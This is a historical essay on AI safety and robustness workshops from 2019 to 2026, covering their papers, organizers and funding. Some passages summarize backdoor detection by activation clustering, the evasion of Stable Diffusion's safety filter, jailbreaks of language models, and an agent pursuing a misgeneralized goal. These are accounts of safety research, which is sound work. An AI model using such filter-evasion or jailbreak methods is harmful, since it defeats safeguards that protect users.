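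Other workshops took over parts of the subject, and one of them had met before the New Orleans workshop. Two of the conferences in the table, AAAI and IJCAI, are long-established and cover all of artificial intelligence.

| Workshop | Conference | Known editions | Known number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning (after 2019) | ICML | Online, July 2020; online, 23 July 2021 | At least 125 in 2020; 108 in 2021 |
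| SafeAI | AAAI | Honolulu, 27 January 2019; New York, 2020; online, February 2022; Washington, 13–14 February 2023 | 22 in 2019 |
| AISafety | IJCAI | Macao, 11–12 August 2019; online, January 2021 (the 2020 edition); online, August 2021; Vienna, 24–25 July 2022; Macao, 21–22 August 2023 | 20 in 2019, plus an invited talk |
| Machine Learning Safety | NeurIPS | Online, 9 December 2022 | – |

### Uncertainty and robustness

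The ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness, which Tom Dietterich helped run in 2019, went online for the next two summers. In March 2020, Balaji Lakshminarayanan posted that year's *Call for Papers*. The abstract in ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* keeps the example of a digit classifier that confidently labels a cat, and adds benchmarks for performance under distributional shift to the list of subjects.

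The ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning was much bigger than any of the safety workshops. ICML's *Poster Session (click to see links)* lists at least 125 posters for 2020. The organizers' list of *accepted papers* for 2021 has 108, about three times as many as the New Orleans workshop accepted. People from the safety series continued to take part. According to ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, the seven organizers in 2021 included Dietterich and Silvia Chiappa, who had helped to run the New Orleans workshop. Jacob Steinhardt and David Duvenaud co-wrote posters in 2020, as did Percy Liang and Adrian Weller in 2021.

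One of Liang's papers, "Accuracy on the Line", reported a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on unfamiliar data. Suppose three classifiers get 90%, 92% and 94% of ordinary test images right, and 70%, 74% and 78% of images from a new source. A developer could use the ordinary test to choose between them, because their ranking is the same on both sets of images. But the ordinary test wouldn't show that the best classifier will fail on 22% of the new images instead of 6%, the kind of surprise that the New York organizers had asked about.

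Questions about objectives almost disappeared. Only one of the 108 titles from 2021, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, is plainly about whether an agent pursues the right goal. Pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy because the agent stays competent. For example, an agent trained on game levels where a coin was always at the far right may have learned to run right rather than to collect coins. If the designer moves the coin, the agent will skilfully run past it. This failure involves both distributional shift and a wrong objective, so the paper would have suited the New Orleans workshop well.

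### Safety workshops with formal proceedings

CSER counted 22 papers at the SafeAI workshop in Honolulu in January 2019 and credited such workshops with giving safety research a publication venue. This was accurate for Honolulu, because Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published the papers in *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) a week before the meeting. CSER had used the same words about Barcelona, where the claim was somewhat overstated.

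Formal proceedings probably also affected who came, since they suit engineers who need a citable report better than researchers who hope to publish the same work at NeurIPS. The five editors included one from Lockheed Martin and one from CEA LIST, a French research institute, and two of the five sessions covered automated driving and safety requirements. A speaker from DARPA, the American military research agency, gave a keynote on "Assured Autonomy".

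The programme was still more evenly balanced than the one in New Orleans, where adversarial examples were by far the most common subject. Judging by their titles, five or six of the 22 Honolulu papers were about goals, side effects or interruption, and four were about attacks. Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial robustness for AI safety, between his talks on similar subjects in Long Beach and New Orleans. In another invited talk, subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", Peter Eckersley discussed impossibility theorems in value alignment.

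The best paper, by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM, addressed the backdoors that Gu and colleagues had demonstrated at the 2017 security workshop. Their method, activation clustering, groups training images by the activations they produce inside the network. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker may both be labeled "speed limit" but produce different activations, so the poisoned images can form their own cluster. Because the method requires the training images, it can help a company that trains its own model on data from strangers, but not the customer in Gu and colleagues' main scenario, who receives only a finished model.

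SafeAI moved to New York in 2020, where AAAI also invited position papers for an "AI Safety Landscape" initiative. The workshop met online in 2022, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists nine editors for that year's proceedings in *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022). By 2023 it ran for two days, with nine sessions. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) list these in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* under headings such as assurance and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023* (2023) includes a paper co-written by Stuart Russell on learning a reward from several teachers.

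The AISafety workshop at IJCAI was closer to the alignment side. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists 20 papers besides the invited talk, and eight or nine, again judging by title, are about objectives or human values. Victoria Krakovna had two papers at the IJCAI workshop and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had one, three months after the New Orleans workshop. It was therefore a meeting place for people from the safety series, although none of them ran it.

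### Side effects, from Macao to NeurIPS

One of Krakovna's papers and Hadfield-Menell's were both about side effects, such as the vase that a box-moving robot knocks over. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues penalized an agent for closing off possibilities. Let $s$ be the state after the agent acts, $s'$ the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing on that step, and $R(s, x)$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. With $N$ possible states, the penalty is

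$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\{R(s', x) - R(s, x),\, 0\}.$$

Suppose the box can be in its old or its new place and the vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states. A robot that does nothing can still reach all four. If it moves the box, it can move it back, so the penalty is zero. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, and the penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The reward function needs no term for vases. But the same rule penalizes any irreversible step, including one the owner wanted, such as cutting a cake.

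"Conservative Agency", by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Tadepalli and Aseem Saxena sought a justification for such penalties in a paper at the 2022 NeurIPS Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. They considered an agent that starts with an imperfect objective and learns the true one later, and showed that it solves this problem by trading its present reward against its ability to do a range of future tasks.

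In an invented example, a robot can take a shortcut that is worth 3 now but breaks a vase. It will later learn its real task, which is worth 10 and has an even chance of requiring the vase. Taking the shortcut is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 on average, and going round is worth 10, so the robot goes round. As in the off-switch game, the robot is cautious because it is uncertain about its objective. It would take the shortcut if it were sure that nobody would ever need the vase. Turner and colleagues tested their version only in two small grid worlds.

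### The 2022 workshop on machine learning safety

This NeurIPS workshop is the strongest candidate for a successor. Dan Hendrycks, Krakovna, Dawn Song, Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organized it. Steinhardt had organized the first four safety workshops and Krakovna the fifth, for which Carlini had reviewed papers. David Krueger, another former organizer, spoke on "Sources of Specification Failure".

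The organizers expected "long-term and long-tail safety risks" to grow in importance. The phrase covers both future systems with the wrong goals and existing systems that encounter rare situations. The organizers divided the subject into robustness, monitoring and alignment, which had all been in the Sydney call, and systemic safety, which was new. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle it, for instance by defending against cyberattacks or improving public officials' decisions.

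Unlike their predecessors, the organizers talked openly about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how their work related to that risk. The total was nearly 15 times what Open Philanthropy had given the 2017 security workshop. The prizes for explaining the connection might lead some researchers to think seriously about it, but they could also just pay for the relabelling that Open Philanthropy had worried about in 2017.

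The papers covered both sides of the old series, and several took up problems from the earlier workshops.

- Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, the weakness that Milli and colleagues had found in their obedient robots. They worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models before the agent draws faulty conclusions about the reward.
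- Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Elizabeth Barnes surveyed about 1,000 American workers. Most respondents liked the idea of settling policy through some form of reflection, such as a long period of thought, even if it reached the opposite of their own view. Support weakened in a second survey designed to break the result. Owain Evans had wanted agents to act on considered judgments in 2017, and this is some evidence that the public might accept such a target.
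- De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested certified defences, the broad family that includes the interval bound propagation presented in Montreal. They found that these defences had worse accuracy than uncertified ones, and worse robustness and fairness too.
- Rando, Paleka and colleagues, including Florian Tramèr from the security workshops, took apart the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They could easily get disturbing pictures past it. They also found that it aimed to block sexual content but ignored violence and gore.

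The filter had both kinds of failure, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. It let violent pictures through because its designers did not build it to block them, and its lack of robustness made it easy to evade.

Two other events that winter were less formal. Krueger and Orpheus Lummis hosted a social gathering on machine learning safety, according to *NeurIPS 2022*, a programme of trustworthy machine learning events. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) advertised a day of discussion groups and short talks alongside the conference. The unconference did not need the workshop chairs' approval, which became more of an advantage as competition for workshop places increased.

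### Workshops in 2025 and 2026

ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. Neu and Paquette (2026) wrote in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they made the selection themselves. They were confident that all of the about 70 proposals that passed a first round would have made great workshops. When a group wanted to repeat its workshop, Neu and Paquette sometimes gave the subject to new organizers instead.

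NeurIPS was similarly selective, accepting 102 of 477 submissions for December workshops to be split between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). It also limited each workshop to eight organizers, two fewer than ran ICML's 2019 security workshop. ICLR's chairs tried to keep the same topics, speakers and organizers from recurring too often across workshops (ICLR, 2026).

These conditions make any workshop series hard to sustain. If ICML chose workshops at random, at its 2026 acceptance rate of about 18%, a workshop would be accepted three years in a row less than 1% of the time. Good proposals have better odds, but a group of volunteers can no longer count on returning the way Steinhardt and his colleagues did three times in 18 months.

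Words in the titles give a rough idea of how the conferences now divide up the subject.

| Word in the title | ICML 2026 (44 workshops) | NeurIPS 2026 (102 workshops) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or agentic | 8 | 23 |
| Trust or trustworthy | 4 | 6 |
| Security or secure | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment or aligned | 1 | 2 |
| Robust | 0 | 1 |

Almost no workshops now have robustness in their title, although it was the main subject of the early ones. Workshops with other titles still cover it. For example, uncertainty researchers have a workshop on "epistemic intelligence", in its second edition at ICML, about learning when the unknowns are themselves unknown. ICML lists "AI safety and alignment under objective uncertainty" among its subjects, along with systems that abstain, ask questions or defer to someone else. The Barcelona call had listed those topics under awareness and value learning.

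Alignment has also split across several workshops. ICML's 2026 programme had separate workshops on pluralistic alignment (aligning systems with people who disagree), mechanistic interpretability (working out what a network computes by examining its parts) and failures of AI agents. Another, on technical AI governance, was only in its second edition, and its organizers complained that their field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue", according to ICML. ICLR had workshops on recursive self-improvement and on "lifelong agents", which it says have to stay aligned with human values as they keep learning in use.

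The most active series with safety in its name is Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond. ICML hosted the second edition in July 2026, and the third is due at NeurIPS in Sydney in December. ICLR had an Agents in the Wild workshop earlier in the year, where one of the papers was about hidden signals in preference labels, according to *Two papers accepted at ICLR 2026 workshops* (2026). Three editions in a year is a faster pace than that of the old series, perhaps because agents have become such a popular topic. According to Neu and Paquette, at least 60 of ICML's proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and many of them overlapped even in their invited speakers.

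Some organizers still try to bring separate groups together. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop at ICLR in 2026, covered interpretability, robustness and safety. Its organizers asked for papers on formal verification, calibrated trust between people and systems, and how to intervene when an agent goes wrong. Its scope was therefore close to that of the New Orleans call, and its papers were also non-archival. The organizers of Trustworthy AI for Good invited safety researchers to meet people who work on policy and on AI for social good (AI4GOOD, *ICML 2026 Workshop*, 2026). They objected to the division between studying a model by itself and studying its effects on a whole population.

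Robotics has kept the older engineering approach. NeurIPS held a workshop on "safe-assured" robotic systems in 2025. One of its nine organizers, Alois Knoll, had co-written papers on the safety of self-driving vehicles for both SafeAI and AISafety in 2019. Part of the research on adversarial examples now deals with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. A NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling included a talk about failed attempts to find images that jailbreak one model and then work on another (*List of accepted papers*).

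### Separate conferences and main-conference tracks

Safety researchers now also have conferences of their own. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. Nicolas Papernot, who had organized the security workshops of 2017 to 2019, helped found it. Unlike most workshops, it publishes proceedings with full papers. The nonprofit FAR.AI runs the Alignment Workshop, a series that also began in 2023. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with Stuart Russell as president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

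Another meeting, the Technical AI Safety Conference, held its third edition in Oxford on 14 May 2026. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* describes it as a free one-day event that requires no research experience. It differs from a workshop only in that it isn't attached to a larger conference. Its organizers therefore don't have to compete for a room, but they also can't draw in people who came for talks on other subjects, such as image recognition.

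The main conferences have also made room for safety. AAAI ran a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on alignment in 2025, and ICLR's 2025 call for papers had a subject area for alignment, fairness, safety and privacy. In 2016, the organizers of a workshop could decide that a paper on off switches was on topic. An author can now submit the same paper to a main conference, where a reviewer who has chosen the subject can assess it and, if accepted, it counts as a full publication.

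This may help explain why SafeAI and AISafety seem to have stopped. The latest call on SafeAI's website, from AAAI (2022), is for the 2023 edition, the year of AAAI's first special track. dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* lists no volume after 2023, when the workshop merged with one on safe reinforcement learning. The timing fits, but no organizer is known to have given this as the reason.

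### Where the later workshops came from

The later workshops may have continued a tradition that the early ones started, or they may have arisen for other reasons, mainly the spread of language models and more money and people in the field. The evidence varies considerably by venue.

The organizers of the safety series had little to do with SafeAI or AISafety. SafeAI met in January 2019, more than three months before the New Orleans workshop. None of the 17 people who edited the five AISafety volumes and the SafeAI volumes of 2019, 2022 and 2023 was among the 18 organizers of the five early workshops. Two of the editors did come from sponsors of those workshops. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who edited volumes in both series, came from CSER, which had helped to pay for Barcelona, and Richard Mallah came from the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to pay for New York. Anqi Liu, an editor of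 the joint volume in 2023, was apparently the same researcher who had spoken about covariate shift in Long Beach.

The personal links are much stronger for the 2022 NeurIPS workshop. In *ML Safety*, Hendrycks names Song and Steinhardt as his doctoral advisers at Berkeley, and he had run the uncertainty workshops with Dietterich. The date also suggests that language models are not the whole explanation. The workshop met nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so organizers had planned it and authors had written their papers before the boom that followed. However, some of those papers were already about language models.

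The organizers did not present the workshop as a successor to the earlier ones. They announced it as the first, to their knowledge, at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. This is consistent with the history, since the earlier calls had avoided the subject, but people don't usually describe the next edition of a series that way. Three and a half years had also passed since the New Orleans workshop. Steinhardt would have been supervising Hendrycks in any case, so the continuity may have been in a research group and its interests, with the workshops as one product of them.

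It is hard to choose between the two explanations by looking at funding. Hendrycks's fellowship from Open Philanthropy seems to fit the second, which involves new funding, but Open Philanthropy had also been a main donor to the grant programme behind the New York workshop and a sponsor of the Barcelona one. It supported the same small circle of people throughout, and would probably have continued without the workshops.

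The security and trustworthiness workshops have their own published lists of predecessors. *Related Workshops*, from a 2023 ICLR workshop, and a longer list from a 2022 workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning both go back to Machine Learning and Computer Security in December 2017. Neither list includes Aligned Artificial Intelligence, which met the next day, or any other workshop from the safety series. This is only weak evidence that the organizers did not connect the safety series with their own workshops, because both lists also leave out the 2018 security workshop in Montreal, which certainly belonged on them.

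Workshops on the safety of agents would very probably exist in 2026 even if the early series had never taken place. The 2026 workshops are mostly about language models and agents, and the number of proposals has grown far faster than the influence of a small circle of former organizers could explain. It is less certain that the December 2022 workshop would have happened without the early series, because two of its five organizers had already spent years asking robustness researchers and alignment researchers to submit papers to the same event.
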